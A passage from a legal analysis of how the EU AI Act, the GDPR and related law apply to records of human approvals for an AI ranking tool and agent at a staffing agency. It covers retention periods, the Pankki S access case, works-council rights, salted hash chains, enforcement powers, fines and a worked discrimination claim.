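The approval record is much more useful under Article 86 of the AI Act. Suppose the recruiter had read an applicant's file and moved the applicant from 4th place to 9th. Under the GDPR, the agency could say that a person made the decision, so Article 15(1)(h) didn't require an explanation of the tool's logic (although WP251 considers one good practice). Under Article 86, the agency would have to explain what the tool contributed and what the recruiter did with it. A record containing the tool's ranking, the recruiter's ranking and the reason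 for the change would provide most of that explanation. Article 86 doesn't require the agency to tell the applicant the recruiter's name.

The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will matter most for decisions with real human involvement.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules, but Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies. Read literally, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. But the right it grants depends on there being a high-risk system, and the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The better reading is that nobody can rely on Article 86 before then. An applicant's lawyer could still argue for the earlier date, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists.

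Article 86 may not apply to older tools even after December 2027, because the exemption for unchanged systems already on the market seems to cover that article too. An applicant ranked by an unchanged tool from 2027 might have no right under Article 86, but she would keep her rights under the GDPR.

### What guidance on generative AI adds

Data-protection authorities have published a good deal on generative AI. Most of it is about training models on personal data, and none of the main documents prescribes an approval record for each action an AI agent takes.

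The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, revised its orientations on generative AI in October 2025. They are addressed to those institutions, which have their own data-protection regulation, so a staffing agency can treat them only as advice. The Supervisor notes that an institution that uses AI output to assess individuals may be making automated decisions, in which case it must guarantee human intervention. The Supervisor considers this particularly important for agents that act without human guidance. The orientations' remarks on traceability cover how an institution processes data and manages datasets, mainly so that it can respond when people exercise their rights. An institution could follow the orientations and still have no record of who approved a particular email.

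*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper in the Supervisor's TechDispatch series, is closer to the subject. It questions common assumptions about oversight, such as the belief that adding a person to the process is enough to prevent harm, and discusses what reviewers need in order to do the job. It describes possible measures but does not prescribe a format for records.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 answers the Irish authority's questions about whether an AI model trained on personal data can be anonymous, when a developer can rely on its legitimate interests, and what follows if the training was unlawful. A developer that calls its model anonymous must be able to prove it, for instance with records of the design and of tests that tried to extract personal data. The opinion expressly excludes automated decision-making, so it does not cover human approvals.

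The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published for consultation in July 2026, are narrower still. They cover private organisations that collect training data from the internet. The timestamps they recommend are for the scraped data, to help keep it accurate.

France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, has published guidance for users of AI as well as developers. In its 2024 questions and answers on generative AI, it advises organisations to start from a specific need, decide which uses to allow and which to forbid, and train the staff who will use the system. A list of permitted uses would help the agency decide which actions its agent may take alone, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone approved the others.

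In the UK, the ICO's general guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, is more useful for agents that make significant decisions about people than its publications on generative and agentic AI. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and that test is the same whether a language model or a simple formula produced the output. The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI says that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use it, but the report explores future developments and is not formal guidance. The ICO's 2024 response to its consultation on generative AI covers the legal basis for web scraping, purpose limitation, accuracy, individual rights and the division of responsibility between companies, but not approval by a human reviewer.

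### Joint guidelines and the proposed change to Article 22

The EDPB and the European Commission are working on joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them in 2026. An EU official said in March that the guidelines would not wait for pending changes to the law (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). The draft still hadn't appeared when Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, but a final version was possible by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026). The guidelines could clarify whether the agency can use one record of a recruiter's review as evidence under both Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR.

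Article 22 of the GDPR may itself change under a second proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission published in November 2025. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It would also let a firm rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban.

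The member states' first compromise text dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026), from May, amended the article again but went back to describing it as a right. It kept the three exceptions and the right to human intervention but did not define meaningful involvement.

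EU ambassadors agreed the Council's final negotiating position, which replaces those drafts, on 21 October 2026. By 25 October, Parliament had no position, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Negotiations can't start until Parliament adopts a position. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

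If the Commission's version of the contract exception became law, the agency would have a stronger argument for letting its tool reject applicants without prior approval. A recruiter's ability to read 60 applications would no longer by itself defeat that argument. Fewer rejections would need an approval record, but more applicants would be entitled to a review afterwards. The agency would need to record each request for review, who handled it, what they considered and whether they changed the result.

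## How long to keep the log and who may see it

An approval record protects the agency only while it exists, but almost every entry in it is about a person. The March record contains Eva Lind's name, shows that she didn't open the timesheets and records the timing of her decision to the second. A record for a shortlist also contains the scores of 60 applicants and a recruiter's remarks about some of them. Storing this information counts as processing personal data under the GDPR, so the agency must justify each field and delete it when the justification ends.

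### What the GDPR allows in each field

The agency first needs a legal basis for keeping each record, which depends on the type of record. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will oblige it to keep the ranking tool's system log, and that obligation is a legal basis under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR. The AI Act doesn't require an approval record for a credit note, so the agency would normally rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), such as defending itself against the warehouse client, and would have to weigh them against Lind's interests. Her consent would be a doubtful basis, as a job applicant's would be. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, she may object for reasons particular to her situation, but the agency can still keep the record if it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims.

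Data minimisation limits the record to what its purpose requires, and storage limitation sets an end date. They affect each field differently:

- **Approver:** The record exists to show who decided, so it needs a name or a user code that leads to one.
- **Content proposed:** An exact copy matters in a dispute, but the agency can store the draft once and put only a reference and a hash in the log.
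- **Documents shown:** Titles, and whether she opened each document, are enough. A recording of her screen would also capture her private messages.
- **Times:** The four times in the March record are enough. Tracking her mouse would add surveillance without proving that she understood what she read.
- **Reason:** Free text is the riskiest field. "Often off sick" is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A list of standard reasons with a short optional comment reduces the risk, although busy recruiters may just pick the first reason on the list.

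The agency should also log who views stored records. AESIA suggests recording the viewer's identity, permission level and location, with the date and time. In an office of 60 people, the location would mostly show who works from home, so the agency could leave it out.

### Retention periods in the AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, contains these periods:

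| Provision | Who keeps the records | What they keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18(1) | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents, certification decisions and the declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Article 19(1) | Provider | Automatically generated logs under its control | As long as suits the intended purpose, and at least six months |
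| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatically generated logs under its control | As long as suits the intended purpose, and at least six months |

The ten-year retention period applies to the signed test reports in the technical documentation, but not to logs of everyday use. The names of the vendor's testers may therefore stay on file for a decade. The Act sets no retention period for an approval record that the agency keeps outside the ranking tool, because Article 26(6) covers only logs that the system generates automatically.

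Other EU or national law, "in particular" data-protection law, takes precedence over both log provisions and could require a longer or shorter period. But the GDPR sets no number of months, so its general principle of storage limitation is unlikely by itself to override a specific six-month minimum. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen points out that the minimum helps a firm argue that keeping personal data in its logs for six months is necessary. The minimum doesn't show that the logs need to include any particular field.

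Six months will often be too short a time to keep a ranking tool's log. The head of recruitment may need a year of rankings to notice that applicants with career breaks rank low, and a rejected applicant may have years to sue.

Financial institutions subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law keep their logs as part of the documentation that law requires. The provision covers "their high-risk AI systems", not just systems for financial decisions, so its wording includes a bank's own tool for ranking job applicants. It doesn't expressly remove the six-month minimum, so a cautious bank would keep the logs for at least that long.

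Some guides give a retention period that is not in the Act. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12* says that deployers must keep logs for at least a year if they exercise public authority or are EU institutions, and cites Article 26(5). Neither the amended text nor the European Commission's page on Article 26 contains this one-year minimum. Article 26(5) is about monitoring, and Article 26(8), the paragraph on public authorities, requires them to register their use of the system.

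### The CNIL's shorter periods for access logs

Among the records on which a regulator has published detailed advice, ordinary access logs, which show who opened or changed which file, are the closest to an approval record. CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a non-binding French recommendation, advises keeping them for six months to a year. Each entry should identify the individual user, the time, the type of operation and the data concerned, without copying the data itself. CNIL applied the same retention period to web-filtering logs in March 2026, according to Mondaq.

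The upper limit exists because access logs mainly serve security. A firm uses them within days or weeks to spot an intrusion, while a large store of old logs attracts attackers and tempts managers to use it for other purposes. The CNIL accepts up to three years in most cases where misuse of the data would seriously harm people and the firm has documented procedures for investigating such misuse. A firm may keep a log longer if a law requires it or the log has a specific purpose, such as proving in litigation that the parties had access to the documents.

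An approval record fits that last category better than the general one, because its purpose is to prove how someone reached a decision, and that proof may be needed only years later. The agency should therefore separate the two kinds of data. It can delete the log of everyone who opened an applicant's file after a year and keep the record of the decision to reject her for longer.

### Limitation periods and a smaller archive

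A limitation period is the time within which someone must bring a legal claim. This period can justify keeping evidence after the agency has stopped using it, but only if that evidence would matter to such a claim.

In France, for example, CNIL's *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026), a table of retention periods for staff data, lists five years for the files of rejected applicants, in case they claim discrimination. The period starts when the job is filled and applies to both employers and recruitment agencies. During those years the files belong in an intermediate archive, separated from the recruiters' database physically or by restricted access rights. Only specially authorised people may consult the archive, for a stated reason and on a particular occasion.

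Periods differ greatly between countries. German law has traditionally given a rejected applicant two months to raise a discrimination claim in writing and another three months to sue, so German employers often delete applications after about six months. An agency that recruits in both countries can't apply the French period everywhere.

A limitation period alone does not always justify keeping a log. The CNIL says a firm may not decide how long to keep its access logs based solely on the limitation period for criminal misuse of the data by its staff. Otherwise every firm could keep every log for years in case an employee had misused the data. A rejected applicant's claim is different because it concerns the decision itself, which the agency made knowing she might challenge it.

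At the end of the first year, the agency might reduce a shortlist's record to the criteria, the scores, both rankings, the list of applications the recruiter opened, her decision and her reasons. It would delete the exact time she opened each file.

### The Pankki S case

People whose data appear in a log can ask to see it. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), the Court of Justice decided how much they may learn about the employees whose actions the log records.

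J.M. was an employee and customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had looked at his data, exactly when, and why.

The bank refused to name the employees who had consulted J.M.'s data but explained why they had done so. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. The bank wanted to know whether J.M. was that debtor, which might have created a conflict of interest. Its internal audit department concluded that there was no conflict. Every employee who had consulted the data had given the auditors a statement of their reasons. Finland's data-protection authority sided with the bank because it considered the log data to be about the employees, not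 J.M. He took the authority to court, and the Finnish court referred the case.

The Court held that the right of access covers requests made after the GDPR took effect, even if the processing happened earlier. It treated each consultation as processing of J.M.'s data. He was entitled to know the purposes of the consultations and their dates, because the dates let him check whether the bank had a lawful reason at the time. A copy of the log might be necessary to give him this information, since it also shows how often people consulted his data.

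Different rules apply to the employees' names. Article 15 gives people a right to know the recipients of their data, but employees who act under the employer's authority and on its instructions are not recipients. Their names are also their own personal data. An employer therefore has to disclose the names only if the person asking needs them to exercise their GDPR rights effectively, and only after taking the employees' rights into account. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but didn't allege that his colleagues had acted without instructions. He could complain to the data-protection authority, which can demand the information from the bank.

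The ruling applies to all employers, since the Court found that neither the bank's regulated business nor J.M.'s double role made a difference.

Denmark's authority changed its practice as a result. It had treated logs as a security tool outside the right of access, according to Clemens Advokatfirma's *Insight Into Personal Data Processing Includes Log Files* (2025). Its rule of thumb is now that an employer must name the employee if the person asking gives a specific purpose, but may withhold the name if the request is general. This rule is easier to apply than the Court's test but arguably more generous to the person asking, because it doesn't require the name to be essential.

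### When an applicant asks who rejected her

Suppose the applicant for the clinic receptionist's job whom the tool ranked 41st asks the agency in May 2028 who approved her rejection. The agency has to tell her that the tool processed her application at 10:12 on 9 March 2028 to rank candidates. If a recruiter opened the application afterwards, she is also entitled to know the date and purpose.

If no recruiter opened an applicant's file, the recruitment agency has no consultation to report. The applicant would then learn that nobody had read her application, which is far more useful to her than a recruiter's name and could support a complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR.

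She can also ask to see what the recruiter wrote about her. The Court repeated in *Pankki S* that opinions and assessments count as personal data if they relate to the person. The agency should tell recruiters that applicants may read the "reason" field.

The agency would normally not have to name the recruiter. *Pankki S* concerned employees who consulted data, not one who made a decision, but the Court's reasoning about instructions and employees' rights fits both. If the recruiter signed the rejection email, the applicant already knows the name, and withholding it would protect little.

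The answer may be different if the applicant suspects that a former boss, now at the agency, rejected her out of spite. Whether the agency handled her data lawfully could then depend on who the recruiter was. The agency could first confirm whether the former boss had worked on her application, which might settle the matter without revealing anyone else's name. An employee who opened her file out of curiosity would not have been following instructions, so the Court's reason for not treating staff as recipients would not apply.

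Under Article 18(1)(c) of the GDPR, a person who needs their personal data for a legal claim can require the controller to keep it, even if the controller no longer needs it.

### Monitoring the people who approve

Records that show whether an applicant got a fair review also show how fast a recruiter works and how often she disagrees with the tool. The agency has good reason to check both, but the CNIL warns that reusing security logs for any other purpose is likely to be misuse. To use review times to test the quality of its oversight, the agency must state that purpose from the start. Using the same figures to decide bonuses would be a new purpose, and would probably encourage recruiters to leave files open when they aren't reviewing them.

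A less intrusive check starts with figures for the whole team. The head of recruitment would look at one person's decisions only if those figures or a complaint gave her a reason. Staff should know in advance that the agency plants errors in tests, but they needn't know which proposals contain them.

The GDPR requires the agency to tell approvers what it records about them, why, and for how long. The CNIL suggests showing them a notice when they sign in. Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. At the agency, this would clearly cover temporary workers whom the tool ranks for their next job. It is less clear that recruiters are "subject to" a tool they operate, but the GDPR would still require the agency to inform them about its log. Article 26(11) separately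 gives job applicants a right to be told about the tool.

National employment law can go much further. In Germany, a works council, elected by employees, has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance (Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act). The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An approval service that stores names and decision times qualifies. A German agency with a works council would therefore need the council's agreement before switching the service on. If they could not agree, a conciliation board would decide. When a works council has to assess the use of AI, the law also treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays.

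The Hamburg Labour Court reached a different result in January 2024, when a works council tried to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did. The agency's approval records, by contrast, exist to let the employer see what staff do.

A works agreement could specify who may read the records, ban their use for ranking staff, and require a council member to be present when a manager examines one person's decisions. It can't authorise more than the GDPR permits. In another German case (C-65/23), the Court of Justice held in December 2024 that such agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements and that national courts can review them fully.

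### Deleting personal data without breaking the hash chain

In a hash chain, each hash depends on all earlier records, so deleting Lind's name from one record would make every later check fail. Blockchains have the same problem on a larger scale, and the EDPB (2026) reports that it was a recurring concern in responses to a public consultation.

The EDPB published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The guidelines favour a central database where it can achieve the same result with less risk, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The agency's log is already central, but the advice on what to put in a blockchain is also useful for a hash chain. Personal data should stay outside the chain, with only a salted or keyed hash stored inside, as PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain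 firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* explains. A salted hash mixes a random number into the data.

For record number i, let d(i) be the personal data, s(i) a long random number and p(i) the rest of the record. The approval service computes

c(i) = H(s(i) || d(i))

h(i) = H(h(i-1) || p(i) || c(i))

The chain contains p(i) and c(i), while d(i) and s(i) are kept in a separate store. To check Lind's name, an auditor combines it with the random number and compares the result with c(i). To erase the name, the agency deletes d(i) and s(i). The auditor can still verify the chain, because calculating h(i) needs only c(i).

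The toy hash function, which keeps the remainder after division by 97, illustrates this. Lind is user 014 and the random number is 5821, so the input 5821014 gives c = 44. If the previous hash is 36 and the credit is €450, the input for the chain is 3645044, which gives 75. After the agency deletes 014 and 5821, anyone can still calculate 75 from 36, 450 and 44.

The random number is essential because without it, someone could hash the names of all 60 employees and see which one matched. If fields have different deletion dates, each field needs its own random number.

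This method has several limits:

- The agency has to build it in from the start. If names are already part of the chained text, it can only delete a whole section of old records, keep that section's last hash as the starting point for the rest, and accept that nobody can check the deleted part.
- What remains may still identify someone. "Finance manager, 24 March 2026" points to Lind if the agency has only one finance manager, so her role has to go into the deletable part. So does any signature she made with her own security key, because the matching public key identifies her.
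- The deletion has to reach backups and exported copies. One forgotten copy of the name and the random number undoes it.
- A dishonest administrator could erase an inconvenient name and call it routine deletion. The chain would still verify. AESIA therefore wants someone to authorise and document every deletion, and the agency can add that authorisation to the chain as a new record, without repeating the deleted data.

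Some systems encrypt the personal data inside the chain and destroy the key when the data are due for deletion. This is weaker than deleting the data, because the encrypted data remain and become readable if someone later breaks the encryption. According to PPC Land, the guidelines also stress this risk.

### A retention schedule for the agency

This schedule is for the receptionist's shortlist of 9 March 2028. It assumes that French law applies, the high-risk rules cover the ranking tool, and the clinic filled the job on 3 April 2028. The six-month minimum for the system log would end on 9 September 2028. "Archive staff" are two authorised people who must record a reason each time they open a file.

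| Field | Purpose | Who can read it | When pseudonymised | When deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action identifier, software and policy versions | Link the approval to the system log | Head of recruitment; archive staff | Contains no names | 3 April 2033 |
| Criteria, scores and the tool's order; unreadable CVs | Find errors and bias; answer claims | Recruiters until the job is filled, then archive staff | From the start, with application numbers | 3 April 2033 |
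| Applications, stored once outside the log | Check the ranking; answer claims | Recruiters until the job is filled, then archive staff | Not practical for a full CV | 3 April 2033 |
| Recruiter's name, role and authority | Show who decided | Head of recruitment for a year, then archive staff | 9 March 2029, with a code; archive staff hold the key | 3 April 2033 |
| Applications she opened; total review time | Show that she considered the cases | Head of recruitment for a year, then archive staff | 9 March 2029, with the same code | 3 April 2033 |
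| Exact times of each step | Check the quality of reviewing | Head of recruitment | Team reports omit names from the start | 9 March 2029 |
| Her order, decision and reasons | Explain the outcome | Recruiters until the job is filled, then archive staff | From the start for applicants | 3 April 2033 |
| Log of who viewed the record | Detect snooping | IT administrator | No, since its purpose is to identify the viewer | One year after each viewing |
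| Routine technical warnings | Maintain the tool | IT administrator | Contains no names | 9 March 2029 |
| Salted hashes and chain hashes | Reveal later changes | Auditors | Contain no names | When the last record in the chain expires |

The March 2026 credit note needs a different schedule. French businesses must keep accounting documents for ten years, so the agency must keep the credit note itself until the end of 2036. Commercial claims in France generally expire after five years. Since the client and the owner both complained in May 2026, the agency could delete the approval record, including Lind's remark about the "good client", in the summer of 2031. Keeping credit notes and shortlists in separate chains makes it easier to delete each kind when its retention period ends.

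A legal claim suspends these deletion dates for the records it concerns. If the applicant sues in February 2033, archive staff have to keep her records until the case is over, but they can still delete those of an applicant for another job. In AESIA's example of a staff-promotion system, one person sets the retention periods and another carries out the deletions, which makes it harder for anyone to delete the records of their own mistakes.

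## What regulators and courts can demand, and what a missing record costs

The agency can restrict who in its office opens an approval record, but it can't withhold the record from an authority or court with the power to demand it. The AI Act, data-protection law and civil procedure all grant such powers. These powers take effect on different dates and carry different consequences for a firm that can't produce a record.

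### Logs, documents and inspections under the AI Act

Article 21, as reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's annotated text of the Act, applies only to providers of high-risk systems. When a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must supply the information that demonstrates conformity and give access to the automatically generated logs under its control. The vendor would have to give the authority access to the ranking tool's log, but Article 21 doesn't mention the agency or the agency's approval records, which are kept in a separate program.

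An authority can demand those records under Article 74, which applies the EU's general market surveillance rules, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems. Those rules let national authorities demand documents and data from businesses and inspect their premises without notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, those businesses include every operator under the AI Act, and therefore deployers. An authority could ask the agency for its approval records to check whether recruiters reviewed each shortlist, as the vendor's instructions required. Article 26(12) also obliges deployers to cooperate.

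The vendor has to disclose more than the agency does. Where relevant and necessary, the authority gets full access to the vendor's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has found other tests and checks insufficient.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. It also says that any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain, so a rejected applicant could trigger an investigation without going to court.

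If the vendor built the ranking tool on its own general-purpose model, the amended Article 75 makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising the vendor, while the agency stays under its national authority. According to the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office's inspectors may copy records, question staff about them and seal the premises. The AI Office can also order a firm to keep data that the firm would otherwise delete on schedule.

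Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have a narrower power under Article 77. Since the amendment, they request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. They can request only documents created or maintained under the AI Act. The ranking log qualifies, and so does a shortlist approval record if the vendor's instructions call for one. It is doubtful whether a record that the agency keeps voluntarily qualifies, and Eva Lind's approval of the March credit note clearly does not. Article 77 does not affect an equality body's powers under other laws.

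### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents without waiting for a request. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days, or ten if someone dies. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. A biased ranking tool sold across the EU might qualify.

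The time limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, and approval records can establish that date. Suppose a recruiter at an agency writes "tool buries career breaks again" in the reason field on 3 February 2028, and the head of recruitment tells the vendor on 25 February. An authority could ask why the agency waited 22 days. The agency might answer that one recruiter's remark doesn't make the whole firm aware of an incident, and the Act doesn't settle the point.

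After reporting an incident, the vendor must investigate it. The vendor may not change the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities, so a hasty fix to the ranking model could itself be a breach. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Article 77 bodies if the incident concerns fundamental rights. The Commission was required to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025 and published a draft that September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

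### Which powers authorities can already use

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not the chapter on enforcement. Several powers are therefore in force with little to enforce.

| Provision | In force from | What it can reach in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 21, access to logs | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Nothing |
| Article 73, serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | Nothing in practice, since the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet |
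| Article 74, market surveillance | 2 August 2026 | Prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy |
| Article 77, fundamental-rights bodies | 2 August 2026 | The few documents that firms keep under those rules |
| Article 99, fines | 2 August 2025 | Prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency duties |

An authority could ask today how the agent tells clients that they are dealing with AI. The approval records might help answer that question, because they show which emails a person read before the agent sent them. The authority could not yet demand the ranking log under Article 21.

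The AI Office has had powers over general-purpose models since August. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Those requests concern the companies' models, not the approval records of the firms that use them.

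### Fines and the misquoted 7%

Failures in logging or human oversight fall under Article 99(4), with a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Warnings about missing logs often cite fines of up to 7% of turnover, but those apply only to prohibited practices, as the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* shows. The last column assumes that the agency is an SME with a turnover of €9 million.

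| Breach | General maximum | Maximum for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% | €630,000 |
| Duties of providers and deployers, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €270,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €90,000 |

The agency may not be an SME, which must have fewer than 250 employees. It has 60 employees in its offices, but temporary workers on its payroll may also count if national law treats them as its employees. A small mid-cap enterprise, the next size class up, also gets the lower limit for the second and third rows, but not for prohibited practices.

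Article 99 does not list a missing approval record as a breach in itself, but the agency risks a fine if, without the record, it cannot show that it followed the vendor's instructions or assigned a competent overseer. The authority also has to consider whether the agency was negligent, how far it cooperated and what measures it had taken, and good records can reduce the fine on each point. If the agency reconstructs a month of approvals and submits them as originals, it commits a separate offence by giving the authority misleading information.

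### What data-protection authorities can do

A data-protection authority can act before 2027. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can order the agency to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks, obtain access to all the personal data involved, and ban the processing. These powers apply whether a record is an automatic log or a recruiter's note.

The GDPR also exposes a small firm to much higher fines than the AI Act does. Breaching its basic principles, including accountability, or its rules on automated decisions can cost up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no reduced cap for small firms. The agency's theoretical maximum is therefore about 74 times the €270,000 it would face under the AI Act. Fines must be proportionate, so it would never pay anything close to that, but the higher maximum gives the data protection authority more leverage over it.

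Italy's authority, the Garante, used these powers in June 2021 against Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy. Foodinho's software scored riders, and the scores affected who could book work. The Garante fined the company €2.6 million, partly because riders had no assured way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision that shut them out of work. It also faulted the company's register of processing activities, a general description of data use that the GDPR requires. The Garante didn't need to prove that any particular rider had received the wrong score, because the missing safeguards were themselves a breach.

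### The Product Liability Directive

In a civil case, the person seeking compensation normally has to prove the claim, often with evidence that the other side holds. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes this easier for people harmed by a defective product. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

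Suppose the vendor launches a scheduling tool in January 2027. In June the tool assigns a temporary worker to a forklift although his certificate has expired. A manager at the agency approves the roster, and the worker has an accident and breaks his leg. If he sues the vendor, the case would develop as follows:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible.
2. At his request, the court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal (Article 9). The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
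3. If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the tool was defective (Article 10).
4. He still has to prove that the defect caused his injury, unless the injury is typical of such a defect, in which case the court presumes this too.
5. The vendor may try to rebut either presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble applies this presumption to products that lack logging functions required by law. Once the high-risk rules apply, a vendor that ignores Article 12 of the AI Act could therefore face a fine and also lose a liability case more easily.

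The manager's approval would not reduce the vendor's liability to the worker, because under Article 13 that liability stays the same even if someone else's act contributed to the accident. The approval record might matter later, if national law lets the vendor recover part of the compensation from the agency. The worker may also find the record hard to get, because Article 9 covers evidence held by the defendant, and the agency is not a defendant. National procedure decides whether a court can order the agency to produce it.

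A claimant has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. His right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short by comparison. A vendor that deleted its logs on schedule, before any accident, could argue that it had not failed to disclose them because it no longer had them. But Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive also lets the court presume a defect if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it and shows that a defect is likely. The vendor would struggle to rebut that presumption without logs.

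The directive covers only harm to natural persons, although an insurer or anyone else who takes over their claim can also sue. The harm must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. The warehouse client can't use the directive to claim its missing €600, because it is a company with a purely financial loss. A rejected applicant can't use it for the lost job opportunity alone. According to the preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

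A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more relevant to her case. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and to make causation easier to prove in fault-based claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. The applicant therefore has to rely on discrimination law, the GDPR and whatever disclosure her national courts allow.

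### One discrimination claim, with and without the record

On 9 March 2028 the tool ranks 60 applicants for a receptionist's job at a clinic, and the agency puts forward five. The applicant in 12th place spent six years raising her children. She sues in France in January 2030, claiming that the tool marks down career breaks and so puts women at a disadvantage. By then the recruiter has left the agency.

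Under EU equality law, she must first establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination. The agency must then prove that there was none. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information can help establish the presumption. If the vendor's log still exists and shows that applicants with career breaks scored nine points lower on average, and that the five people put forward were the tool's top five, that may well be enough to shift the burden of proof to the agency.

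Without an approval record, the agency has only its handbook, which says recruiters review every ranking, and a former employee who can't remember one morning almost two years earlier. The only reason on file for the rejection is the score the applicant is challenging. The agency could still win by justifying how the tool scores career breaks, but it would need the vendor to supply the evidence.

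A missing record can also increase the compensation an employer owes. In *Draehmpaehl* (C-180/95, 1997), the Court of Justice accepted a national limit of three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, but left the employer to prove this because the employer holds all the applications. Germany has such a limit. For a receptionist job paying €2,400 a month, the limit would be €7,200, but an agency that couldn't show how the applicant compared with the others might be unable to rely on it.

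The case looks different if the agency has a record, and how it looks depends on what the recruiter did. These are two possible versions:

| Field | Careful review | Two-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking displayed | 10:26:40 | 10:26:40 |
| Her application opened | 10:41:05 to 10:44:45 | Not opened |
| Her place in the tool's order | 12th | 12th |
| Her place in the recruiter's order | 7th | 12th |
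| Reason | "Good letter. Hasn't used the clinic's booking software; the top five have" | "Best scores" |
| Shortlist approved | 11:31:20 | 10:26:42 |

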